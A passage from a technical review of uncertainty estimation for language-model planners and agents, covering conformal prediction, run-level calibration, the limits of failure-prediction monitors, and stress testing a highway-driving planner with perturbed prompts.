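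KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, so a user with only black-box access cannot run it as designed.

### Sampling frequencies in place of token probabilities

A user who can't see the model's probability for an action can instead use the share of repeated samples that choose that action. Suppose the operator samples the driver five times in each of the 99 calibration cases and counts how many samples choose the right action.

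| Samples with the right action | Cases | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 62 | 62 |
| 4 of 5 | 14 | 76 |
| 3 of 5 | 8 | 84 |
| 2 of 5 | 7 | 91 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 96 |
| 0 of 5 | 3 | 99 |

The 90th case falls in the row for 2 of 5, so the operator keeps any action that at least two samples chose. The car acts if the samples split 4-1 and asks if they split 3-2. But if they split 2-1-1-1, only one action has two votes, so the car acts even though the samples show little agreement.

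The trouble is that the score treats two votes out of five as the same thing in every situation. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, ran into such ties when they built a conformal method from sampling frequencies, and they added two terms to the score:

score = −frequency + λ₁ × normalised entropy − λ₂ × similarity to the most common answer

Higher entropy raises the score of every answer to a question, so an answer with two votes scores worse after a 2-1-1-1 split than after a 3-2 split. Among equally frequent answers to the same question, the similarity term gives a better score to those closer in meaning to the most common answer. The researchers chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on a separate set of questions.

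They drew 30 samples per question. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence would take 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction uses only the ranking of the scores. The table compares the average size of their prediction sets with the average for a standard conformal method that reads token probabilities. Both methods use Llama-2-13B.

| Questions | Allowed error rate | With sampling | With token probabilities |
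| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions | 40% | 2.68 | 3.01 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 |

Giving up token probabilities therefore did little to enlarge the sets, and in most settings the sets were smaller. The exception was WebQuestions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine, at the strictest error rate. Part of the advantage probably comes from the extra terms in the score, which the standard method lacked.

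Those error rates are far too high for a car, and sampling makes lower ones hard to reach. Su and colleagues gave a calibration case an infinite score when the right answer did not appear in any sample. If more than about 10 percent of cases get this score, no finite cut-off can give 90 percent coverage. For the driver, ten or more cases in the bottom row of the first table would move the cut-off to "0 of 5". Every action would then pass, and the car would ask every time. A planner with many self-consistent errors will produce such cases. Ren and colleagues had the same problem when they used 20 varied prompts instead of token probabilities, without conformal calibration. In some scenarios, none of the 20 answers was the right option.

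Conformal prediction is harder to apply to plans in free text, because there is no fixed list of options to test. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses conformal calibration to decide whether a model should answer and which of its sampled answers to show the user. Another approach, conformal factuality, splits a text into claims and deletes those whose risk exceeds the cut-off. It suits a biography better than a plan, because the steps of a plan can depend on each other. For example, deleting "slow down" from "slow down, then merge right" could cause a crash.

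### What the guarantee covers

The 90 percent is an average over situations like the calibration cases, so the chance that a particular decision is right may be higher or lower.

Suppose 80 percent of the driver's decisions are on quiet roads, where the set contains the right action 98 percent of the time, and 20 percent are in dense traffic, where it does so only 58 percent of the time. Overall coverage is still the guaranteed 90 percent (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58). *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of this pattern in language models and notes that exact coverage for each input can't be guaranteed without strong assumptions. As with recalibration, an operator can calibrate separately for quiet roads and dense traffic.

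On WebQuestions with an allowed error rate of 35 percent, the standard method had the expected overall coverage of 65 percent. But when Su and colleagues grouped the questions by the size of their prediction sets, coverage in the worst group was only 47 percent.

The error rate also applies to all decisions, while the operator cares most about those the car makes alone. If the car acts alone in 60 of 100 decisions and asks for help in 40, all ten permitted misses could fall among the 60, for an error rate of 17 percent. KnowNo's kitchen robot acted without help in 33 percent of cases, and 13 percent of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among those it made without help, nearly two in five of those were wrong. I think this is the most important limit for anyone who takes "90 percent coverage" to mean that 90 percent of trusted decisions are right.

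The true error rate also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. The guarantee is an average over all the sets the operator might have collected, so the one they have may give an error rate above the target. With 99 cases and a 10 percent target, about one calibration set in a hundred gives a true error rate of roughly 18 percent or more. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by calibrating to a lower target. With 400 cases, they had to use a target of about 11 percent to be 99 percent sure that the true error rate was no higher than 15 percent.

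Finally, the guarantee depends on who labelled the calibration cases and what they knew. If the expert saw only the text descriptions, "merge left" counts as right in the case with the unseen motorcycle. The guarantee then covers only whether the choice is right given the description, and errors caused by vehicles missing from the description are additional to the 10 percent.

### When the planner changes what it meets next

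The ranking argument holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling all the cases would not change the probability of the data. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. A planner that acts repeatedly breaks this condition, because each action changes the next situation.

Suppose the calibration cases came from a careful driver who stayed far behind trucks. If the planner once follows a truck too closely, the next description will include a shorter following distance than any in the calibration cases, and the one after that may differ even more. The guarantee then no longer applies, just when a mistake would be most dangerous. Lin and colleagues list the assumption of independent data as one reason why standard uncertainty methods do not generally carry over to agents.

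Even without this feedback, 90 percent coverage at each step is weak protection over a long task. If misses were independent, the sets would contain the right action at all ten steps only 35 percent of the time.

Ren and colleagues dealt with both problems by calibrating on whole runs. They score each run as one minus the lowest probability given to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a four-step run had probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.31 and 0.88, the run's score is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. They take the cut-off from the sorted scores of the calibration runs, and the robot applies it at every step. The robot can do this without knowing the later steps, because the lowest probability in a run passes the cut-off exactly when every step passes.

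This also handles the feedback, as long as the people helping the robot choose correctly. While every set contains the right action, the robot takes that action, alone or with help, so it stays in situations like those in the calibration runs. Once a set lacks the right action, the run counts as a failure, and nothing that happens afterwards can add to the error rate.

When a step has several acceptable actions, the person must pick the most probable of them, because the calibration runs followed that rule. If "merge left" ranks above "decelerate" and both are safe, a driver who chooses "decelerate" breaks that rule.

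Whole-run calibration is convincing for short tasks but much less useful for an hour of driving with 3,600 decisions, because almost any run of that length will contain a step where the right action had a very low probability. The cut-off would then admit nearly every action at every step. An operator could instead calibrate on single manoeuvres, such as overtaking, but the guarantee would hold only per manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre would have to start in a situation like those in the calibration runs.

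### Data that shift

The source of cases can also change for reasons outside the planner, such as snow or a new city. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, point to robust conformal prediction, which produces sets that remain valid for every source of cases within a chosen statistical distance of the original one. These sets are larger than those from standard conformal prediction. The operator also has to choose the distance in advance, before there is data from the new conditions to show how far they are from the calibration data.

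Online updating avoids that choice by adjusting the error rate used for the cut-off after every decision:

new rate = old rate + 0.01 × (0.10 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last set lacked the right action and 0 otherwise. After a miss, the rate falls by 0.009 and the next sets get larger. After a hit, it rises by 0.001 and they shrink slightly. The rate can only hold steady if there are nine hits for every miss, so over a long period about 10 percent of the sets miss, however the data change. But the misses can cluster in the first minutes of snow, before the rate has adjusted. The operator also has to learn the right action soon after each decision, and when the car acts alone, often nobody establishes what it was.

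For the same reason, an operator cannot simply watch the error rate to see whether the guarantee still holds. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) separates two quantities for an agent that works in several steps. One is the chance that at least one set in a run lacks the right answer, which conformal prediction limits but nobody can observe during the run. The other is the chance that the agent asks for help at least once, which anyone can estimate by counting such runs. One can rise without the other. For example, a planner that is confidently wrong in snow would often miss the right answer but rarely ask for help, so an operator could mistake its low number of questions for a sign of reliability.

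### Robot planners since KnowNo

Wang and colleagues extended whole-run calibration to teams of up to 15 robots doing household tasks in simulation. In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots make decisions in turn, each with access to the earlier robots' decisions. With GPT-3.5, the teams produced correct plans in 94.6 percent of missions when the target was 90 percent, and in 96.6 percent when it was 95 percent. How often the teams needed help from a person depended mostly on which language model they used.

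| Model | Decisions needing help, 90% target | Decisions needing help, 95% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2-7B | 25% | 40% |

The number of options also mattered. Each robot had 28 possible actions, so a planner that chose for two robots at once had 28 × 28 = 784 options. With Llama 3-8B and a target of 90 percent, it needed help 30 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the robots chose in turn. The highway driver has an advantage here because it chooses from a short list of actions.

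A robot can also turn to a conventional planner before it asks a person for help. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, combined a language model with a planner that tracks the order of sub-tasks. If the language model is unsure how to deliver a drink, and the mission allows an apple instead, the planner switches to the apple. They report that their system needs much less human help than KnowNo for the same success rate, and they attribute this to its smaller sub-tasks. A car could similarly stay in its lane and take a later exit.

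KnowNo and S-ATLAS both met their targets on test cases drawn from the same source as their calibration cases. The results confirm that the mathematics works under that condition, but they are not evidence that the condition will hold on a real road.

Two other systems estimate uncertainty without any guarantee, and each covers something that KnowNo leaves out. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) have a model that accepts images judge from a camera image whether each step of the robot's plan succeeded. If the entropy of the model's answer exceeds 0.6, the robot asks a person. On three tasks with a real arm, this raised success rates from 10–50 percent to 70–80 percent, with a person answering 22–32 percent of the checks. The version without the entropy check never got human help, so the gain reflects both better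 detection and the person's help. The model's stated confidence was too weakly related to accuracy to be useful, and in a separate test on 142 recorded examples the model often failed to state any. Zheng and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to replace their hand-picked threshold.

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines separate estimates of how clear a task is, how familiar it is, and how likely the plan is to succeed. It reports that the combined score tracks actual success more closely than KnowNo's probabilities do. The comparison uses only the probability of KnowNo's best option, so it tests the quality of the score, not the guarantee.

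Their familiarity score may be the most useful part for conformal prediction. They feed the request, the scene and the plan through an open Llama model, so they need only text from the planner. A small network is trained, using only known tasks, to imitate another network with fixed random weights. Its error is small on similar tasks and large on new ones, so the error measures how unfamiliar a task is. An operator who trained such a network on the calibration cases could have the car ask whenever the error is large, whatever the conformal set contains. This check would flag a description of roadworks that the calibration cases never included, but not the missed motorcycle.

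## From the single step to the whole run

Most of the scores so far rate one decision at a time, but a company that runs a booking agent cares whether the customer ends up with the right ticket. Step-level reliability is the chance that a single step is right, and run-level reliability is the chance that the whole run succeeds. Run-level reliability can't be calculated from step-level reliability alone, because it also depends on whether errors fall in the same runs.

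### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Suppose a drive to the next exit takes twenty decisions, each is right 95 percent of the time, and one wrong decision ruins the drive. If errors are independent, 36 percent of drives succeed (0.95²⁰). If the planner gets every decision wrong on one drive in twenty and makes no errors on the others, 95 percent succeed. If no drive ever has more than one error, each of the twenty decisions ruins a different 5 percent of drives, and none succeeds.

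Calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50 percent is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25 percent, but the run succeeds 50 percent of the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25 percent, but the run never succeeds.

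For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If both rates are 95 percent, this gives 90.3 percent at ρ = 0, 92.6 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 95 percent at ρ = 1.

Multiplication always gives the chance that the whole run succeeds if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. Suppose the driver gets the first decision right 95 percent of the time, and each later one 98 percent of the time if nothing has gone wrong yet. A 20-decision drive then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 65 percent. Across all drives, each step may still be right only 95 percent of the time, because errors cluster in drives that have already gone wrong. To estimate these factors, an operator needs records of runs that were flawless up to each step, and such runs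 become rare as the number of steps grows.

Lin and colleagues measured the clustering of errors on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. The simulator includes an expert planner, so they could count a step as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49 percent of runs would have no wrong step by then, but 62 percent had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14 percent and the actual share was 27 percent. Multiplication underestimated the share of runs without a wrong step because errors came in clusters.

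An operator who multiplies stated confidences instead of measured success rates can also overestimate the chance that a run succeeds, because even a slight excess of confidence at each step compounds. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error grew from 0.16–0.20 per answer to 0.36–0.53 for the chain. Since the product can be too low or too high, the operator needs records of complete runs to tell which.

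### Calibration at every checkpoint

The operator can ask the planner during the run how likely the whole run is to succeed, instead of combining step confidences. Lin and colleagues call such estimates calibrated at run level if, at every step, they match the share of runs that succeed. For example, of the runs given an estimate of 70 percent at step 10, 70 percent should succeed, and the same should hold at step 30.

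Their measure is the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs estimates from many points (checkpoints) along each run with that run's final outcome, then computes the ordinary ECE over all the pairs.

The operator needs to know only how each run ended, so nobody has to label individual steps. But pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose 100 cars set out for an exit, and each planner estimates a 60 percent chance of success at step 5 and again at step 30. Fifty cars reach the exit before step 30, and 20 of the 50 still on the road then reach it later. Of the 150 estimates, 90 come from successful runs, which is 60 percent, so the TC-ECE is zero. But 70 of the 100 cars succeeded, so the estimates at step 5 were 10 points too low, and those at step 30 were 20 points too high.

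Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step. Absolute values would hide the change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues tested run-level estimates on two tasks. In HotpotQA, an agent had at most six steps to look up articles and answer a question, and most runs took about three. In ALFWorld, it had up to 50 steps. They compared the model's stated chance of success with a baseline fitted to the outcomes of other runs using only the step number. The table gives gaps in percentage points, and positive gaps mean overconfidence.

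| | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that succeeded | 66% | 72% | 51% | 32% |
| Gap at early steps | −10 | +25 | −12 | +30 |
| Gap at late steps | +29 | +61 | +42 | +83 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.59 | higher than step number | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC, step number | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

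Stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step number did for Gemini, but much worse on ALFWorld. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Llama's stated confidence on ALFWorld was worse than guessing.

The step number predicts failure on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, so the runs still going at step 40 are mostly ones that will hit the limit. A car still in the left lane 300 metres before its exit is in a similar situation, although highway driving has no step limit. An operator can see the car's position without querying the planner.

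All four models were overconfident late in the run, when there is least time left to act on a warning. Pooling all the checkpoints into one score made this hard to notice. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but its pooled score was a TC-ECE of 0.125. A correction fitted to all checkpoints together reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, the same kind of correction brought the TC-ECE below 0.001 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same estimate, with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

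The household runs also show that not every error is final. On average, Qwen3.5-9B made its first wrong step about a third of the way through and stated 86 percent confidence in it. In 60 percent of these runs, it later got back to where it had been, measured by the length of the remaining plan. But only 10 percent of them succeeded, because recovering used up the available steps.

There is little evidence on leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested only on the short task, where just 13 checkpoints counted as late, and the 50-step runs all came from small open models.

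### Ways to combine the steps

Suppose the driver plans an overtaking manoeuvre in four steps and is 90 percent confident in the first, 50 percent in the lane change, and 95 percent in each of the last two. The product is 0.41, the minimum 0.50, the average 0.83 and the last value 0.95. An operator who intervenes when the score is below 0.6 would do so using the product or the minimum, but would let the car continue using the average or the last value.

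SAUP, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives each step a weight that depends on the situation. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the run's risk is the weighted sum of its steps' uncertainties, and a model learns the weights from past runs. If the lane change gets a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the risk is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.37. Equal weights of 0.25 would give 0.175, because the three easy steps would each count as much as the dangerous one.

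UProp, by Duan and colleagues (2025), measures the uncertainty that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from chance in the task. At each step it samples alternative continuations and measures how much the choice of action shifts between them. It then adds up the steps' contributions with the chain rule for mutual information, the quantity used in the first section to measure disagreement between models. The individual contributions also show which decisions add most to the total uncertainty.

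*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes the whole run with a set of features, from its overall course to its small-scale stability, instead of using step scores. A simple model fitted to past runs with known outcomes uses these features to estimate the probability of success. The paper reports good calibration and ranking on eight benchmarks, including tasks outside the training data.

A further method treats the run as a chain of situations. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) estimate how often an agent moves from each situation to the next, and calculate from this the chance that it eventually ends in success. Take a car that is either cruising or boxed in behind other vehicles. In each interval, a cruising car reaches its exit with probability 0.10, fails with 0.02, gets boxed in with 0.10 and otherwise keeps cruising. A boxed-in car fails with probability 0.05, gets free with 0.25 and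 otherwise stays where it is. Writing *c* and *b* for the chances of eventual success from the two situations,

*c* = 0.10 + 0.78*c* + 0.10*b*

*b* = 0.25*c* + 0.70*b*

which gives *c* = 0.73 and *b* = 0.61. The calculation assumes that only the current situation matters, so it would be wrong if a car that has been boxed in for a minute differs from one that has just got stuck.

| Method | Does it need token probabilities? | What else it needs |
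| --- | --- | --- |
| Product, minimum, average, last step | only if the step scores do; stated confidence works without them | nothing |
| SAUP | only if the step scores do | past runs for learning the weights |
| UProp | not in principle, since the frequencies of sampled actions can replace them | several sampled continuations per step |
| Features of the whole run | only for features computed from them | past runs with known outcomes |
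| Chain of situations | no, if the text identifies the situation | past runs to count the transitions |

### Uncertainty that comes from outside the planner

The simple rules, and most of the more elaborate ones, score only what the planner does. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a more general formula. They describe a run as a sequence in which the agent acts, receives an observation and updates a stored state, such as the conversation so far and the contents of a database. If *U* is entropy, the uncertainty of the whole run is

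*U*(run) = *U*(task and request) + Σ [*U*(action | state and last observation) + *U*(observation | action and state)]

where the sum covers all the steps. Dropping the observations leaves the case of a model that reasons in several steps without outside input. Dropping the request as well leaves the sum of the uncertainties of the actions. The largest single term can't exceed that sum, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest term. The common rules are therefore simplified versions of one formula, each of which omits something.

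On the highway, the omitted part includes the car on the entry ramp. The planner may be fully confident about merging right even though what it will observe a second later is very uncertain.

Oh and colleagues tested whether an agent's own model can supply the missing observation terms, using τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a customer played by another language model. The agent's model assigned the customer's messages markedly different probabilities from the model that wrote them, so its probabilities were a poor substitute.

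Interaction can also reduce uncertainty, for example when an agent asks for the travel date. Averaging the uncertainty of the agent's actions does not account for what it learns this way. In the telecom tasks, this average fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an operator watching it would have been more reassured by the failed runs.

Across the retail and telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents, averaged token probabilities and averaged stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, the highest being for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom. Labels for single turns would make better methods easier to develop, but only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed had them.

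### Comparing complete runs

Bouchard and Chauhan adapted repeated sampling to whole runs. For each task, the agent made one attempt at temperature 0, which they scored, and three more at temperature 0.7 for comparison. One of their measures compares the sets of actions used:

overlap = actions used in both runs / actions used in either run

If one drive used "decelerate", "merge left" and "accelerate" and another used "decelerate", "merge left" and "idle", they share two of four distinct actions, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Another measure uses a small language model to classify whether two runs reached the same outcome. The table shows results averaged over five models and four sets of tasks.

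| What the method uses | Average AUROC | Best AUROC | Extra work per task | Token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0.63 | 0.73 | none | needed |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0.69 | 0.89 | one call | needed for one of two methods |
| Agreement between final messages | 0.60 | 0.83 | three runs | not needed |
| Agreement between actions | 0.71 | 0.85 | three runs | not needed |
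| Agreement between outcomes, as judged by a model | 0.69 | 0.87 | three runs and three calls | not needed |

These averages overstate the performance an operator could expect, because they use the best method of each type for each model and set of tasks, and an operator would not know in advance which method that is. The choice of method matters most for token probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging one score over the turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using that score from the first turn alone gave 0.23. Rules modelled on SAUP did not help. The best of them averaged 0.43 on the three τ²-bench task sets, compared with 0.53 for using only the last turn. However, Bouchard and Chauhan had to adapt SAUP and do not present this as a test of the original method.

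Like answers, runs can agree because they are both wrong. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11 percent of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 0.34.

This method needs a simulator, because a car can't drive the same stretch of road four times before deciding whether to trust the first attempt. In a small test on airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only the next action, which an operator can do live. The AUROC was at most 0.59.

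Another reason for caution is that each model had one scored run per task, so every pair behind these AUROCs compares a failure on one task with a success on another. A method can do well on these pairs just by recognising which tasks are hard.

### Two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines this. It opens with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the run could assign every attempt at the easy task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9.

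The twenty runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs.

| Pair | Number | Ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Both runs on the easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied, counts as 4.5 |
| Both runs on the hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied, counts as 4.5 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

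The predictor has an excellent AUROC of 90/100 = 0.900 across the two tasks, but within either task its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

In highway driving, a junction with dense traffic is harder than an empty road. A monitor that raises its risk score whenever the description lists many vehicles will rank failures above successes, because most failures happen in dense traffic. The score would be useful for planning a route or handing over before the junction, but a driver already at the junction could not use it to determine which of two proposed merges is bad.

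To separate the two abilities, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues group runs by model and task and split the usual figure, the pooled AUROC:

pooled AUROC = *w* × AUROC within groups + (1 − *w*) × AUROC across groups

where *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same group. In the Django example, *w* is 18/100. With hundreds of tasks it becomes tiny, because each added task creates pairs with all the others. In the large collections that they examined in detail, more than 99.93 percent of pairs compared different groups. A monitor's ability to tell good from bad attempts at the same task therefore has almost no effect on its pooled AUROC.

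### What monitors detect within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public records of agents repeatedly attempting the same tasks, mostly in programming. They trained monitors on about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models, using features that an observer can see, such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the words used.

| What the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
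| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model's other attempts at the task failed | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On about 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the monitor's AUROC was about 0.67 when pooled across tasks, but within a task it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first twenty turns.

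Monitors from other research groups did no better early in a run. EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its score could only reflect the task. Within a task, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 after up to five steps. Automata, by Cho and colleagues, summarises a run as a sequence of activities. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description, and their version matched the published pooled result on complete runs (0.81 against 0.80). Within a task, the rebuilt version scored 0.51 after one turn.

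The rebuilt Automata also benefited from a leak. Its original test looked at runs a quarter of the way through, when a 40-turn run has produced ten turns and a 20-turn run has produced five, so the number of turns seen reveals the final length. The rebuilt Automata scored 0.63 at this checkpoint, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn that showed about as much of the run. A live monitor can't use the leak because nobody knows yet how long the run will be.

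Access to the models' internals did not solve the problem. Small classifiers trained on the activations of two open models averaged 0.51 within a task. The activations encoded the length of the text so far and the software project being edited, so the classifiers could recognise the task without detecting whether the attempt was going wrong. Seeing only the text may therefore be little disadvantage here.

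The signal is present but weak early in a run. It grew with the length of the run, even when the researchers followed the same runs from turn 1 to turn 10. It was also clearer for weak models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak models may fail in more visible ways, such as repeating a command that does not work, but the models also differ in other ways. These figures cover only groups with both a success and a failure, which were 22 to 41 percent of groups, depending on the collection.

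### The reported 0.85 to 0.94

Developers of earlier monitors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Task difficulty alone can produce a pooled AUROC in or near that range, so these figures no longer count as evidence that a monitor can recognise a failing run, although Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do not show that they are wrong. On one collection of tasks spanning ten subject areas, a label giving each task's difficulty and subject achieved an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the complete current run to a record of the model's other attempts raised the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.92.

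The top figure, 0.94, comes from Automata on complete runs of τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated how well task difficulty alone could predict failure on that benchmark. Scoring each run by the failure rate of the other attempts at its task gave a median AUROC of 0.86 and at most 0.90. Automata's figure is higher, but these failure rates were rough because each task had only about four attempts, and exact rates would have allowed AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. We therefore can't tell whether Automata detected failing runs or hard tasks until somebody tests it within tasks.

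A monitor can estimate a task's difficulty without a record of past attempts. One published model scored 0.84 on unseen programming tasks using only the tasks' properties. However, a simpler predictor that used only the problem description and the name of the software project scored about 0.60, so the difficulty of a new task is not always easy to estimate.

The same doubt applies to the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, where each model's successes and failures came from different tasks. Estimates made before the attempt ranked the outcomes about as well as reviews of the finished work, perhaps because both mainly reflected how hard the task looked.

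### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then asked which kind of information saves more computation. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. A policy picks a task, draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, deducts the run's tokens from the budget and keeps the solution if there is one. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible.

Taking the tasks in turn solved an average of 53 with runs by Qwen3.6-35B and a budget of 2 million tokens. An allocation policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162, and a policy given the true success rates solved 173. The initial estimates came from another model's record on the same tasks, and the policy updated them after each attempt. It also used each task's average token use from the complete records, which an operator starting on new tasks would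 not have.

They tested stopping on runs by another model, Laguna-XS.2, with Automata as the monitor after five turns. Stopping risky runs without choosing which tasks to run solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and was no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the allocation policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

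They simulated monitors with a chosen AUROC within tasks to find out how good a monitor would have to be. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and at about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they evaluated reached 0.50 to 0.55. If a monitor's mistakes fell mainly on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and helped only at 25 million. When tokens are scarce, the allocation policy probably uses them on tasks that usually succeed, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

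These thresholds apply to saving computation, where a missed failure wastes some tokens and a false alarm discards a solution. They do not apply to driving, where a much weaker monitor could be worth having if a missed failure means a crash and a false alarm only means staying behind a truck for another minute. Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful in driving, because an operator can keep the planner away from roadworks and crowded junctions before the drive begins.

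## Stress-testing a planner before deployment

To keep the planner out of traffic it handles poorly, an operator has to know which traffic that is. Records of past drives cover only situations the planner has already encountered, and waiting for it to fail on the road is dangerous. Testers can instead create difficult conditions in a simulator, such as a missing sensor or a reworded description, and see which ones make its decisions worse. The results are useful if the planner responds to these conditions the same way on the road.

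### An adversary rewarded for failures

Testers who try conditions at random may spend most of their effort on harmless ones. Adaptive stress testing is a search, guided by reward, for the conditions under which a system behaves worst. Lee and colleagues used it in 2015 on airborne collision avoidance systems, which are meant to keep aircraft from hitting each other. The method has three parts:

- The simulator contains the system under test and the situation it has to handle.
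- The adversary is a program that changes the conditions one step at a time.
- The reward measures how much worse the system behaves after each change.

In an aircraft test, for example, the simulator could contain two planes, the adversary could decide when one of them climbs or turns, and the reward could grow as they get closer. Over many simulated flights, the adversary tries variations of the changes that earned the highest rewards. The adversary only has to observe what the system does, so black-box access is enough.

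*Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models that drive on a highway. Three of its four authors also wrote the survey that the broad definition of hallucination comes from. The first version was posted in May 2025, and a later one, *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, was accepted to ACL Findings 2026.

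### A frozen traffic scene

Their planner chooses among the same five actions as the highway driver in the earlier examples, but on a four-lane road. A program describes the car and the five nearest vehicles by position, speed, acceleration and lane. The prompt contains this description, an instruction on driving style, three worked examples from similar scenes, and a menu of actions. The program removes impossible lane changes from the menu, such as "merge left" when the car is in the leftmost lane.

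In one scene, the car is travelling at 24.78 metres per second, 9.70 metres behind another travelling at 19.48. The gap closes at 5.30 metres per second, so they will collide in less than two seconds if neither changes speed. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote that this distance was safe, then contradicted itself by writing that it was shorter than its preferred 30 metres, and finally made the sensible choice to decelerate.

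The stress test freezes such a scene and changes only the prompt. Some changes affect the phrasing:

- The style instruction is either "Drive safely and avoid collisions" or a more aggressive one that also asks for speed when it is safe.
- The worked examples are included or left out.
- The vehicles, and the details about each vehicle, appear in the usual order or shuffled.

Other changes imitate faulty sensors:

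- Positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details are missing for all vehicles.
- Small random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2, are added to every reading.

A setting is one combination of these choices. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to keep or remove the four types of reading if at least one must remain. Style, examples, order and noise have two options each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The total is 15 × 16 = 240 settings.

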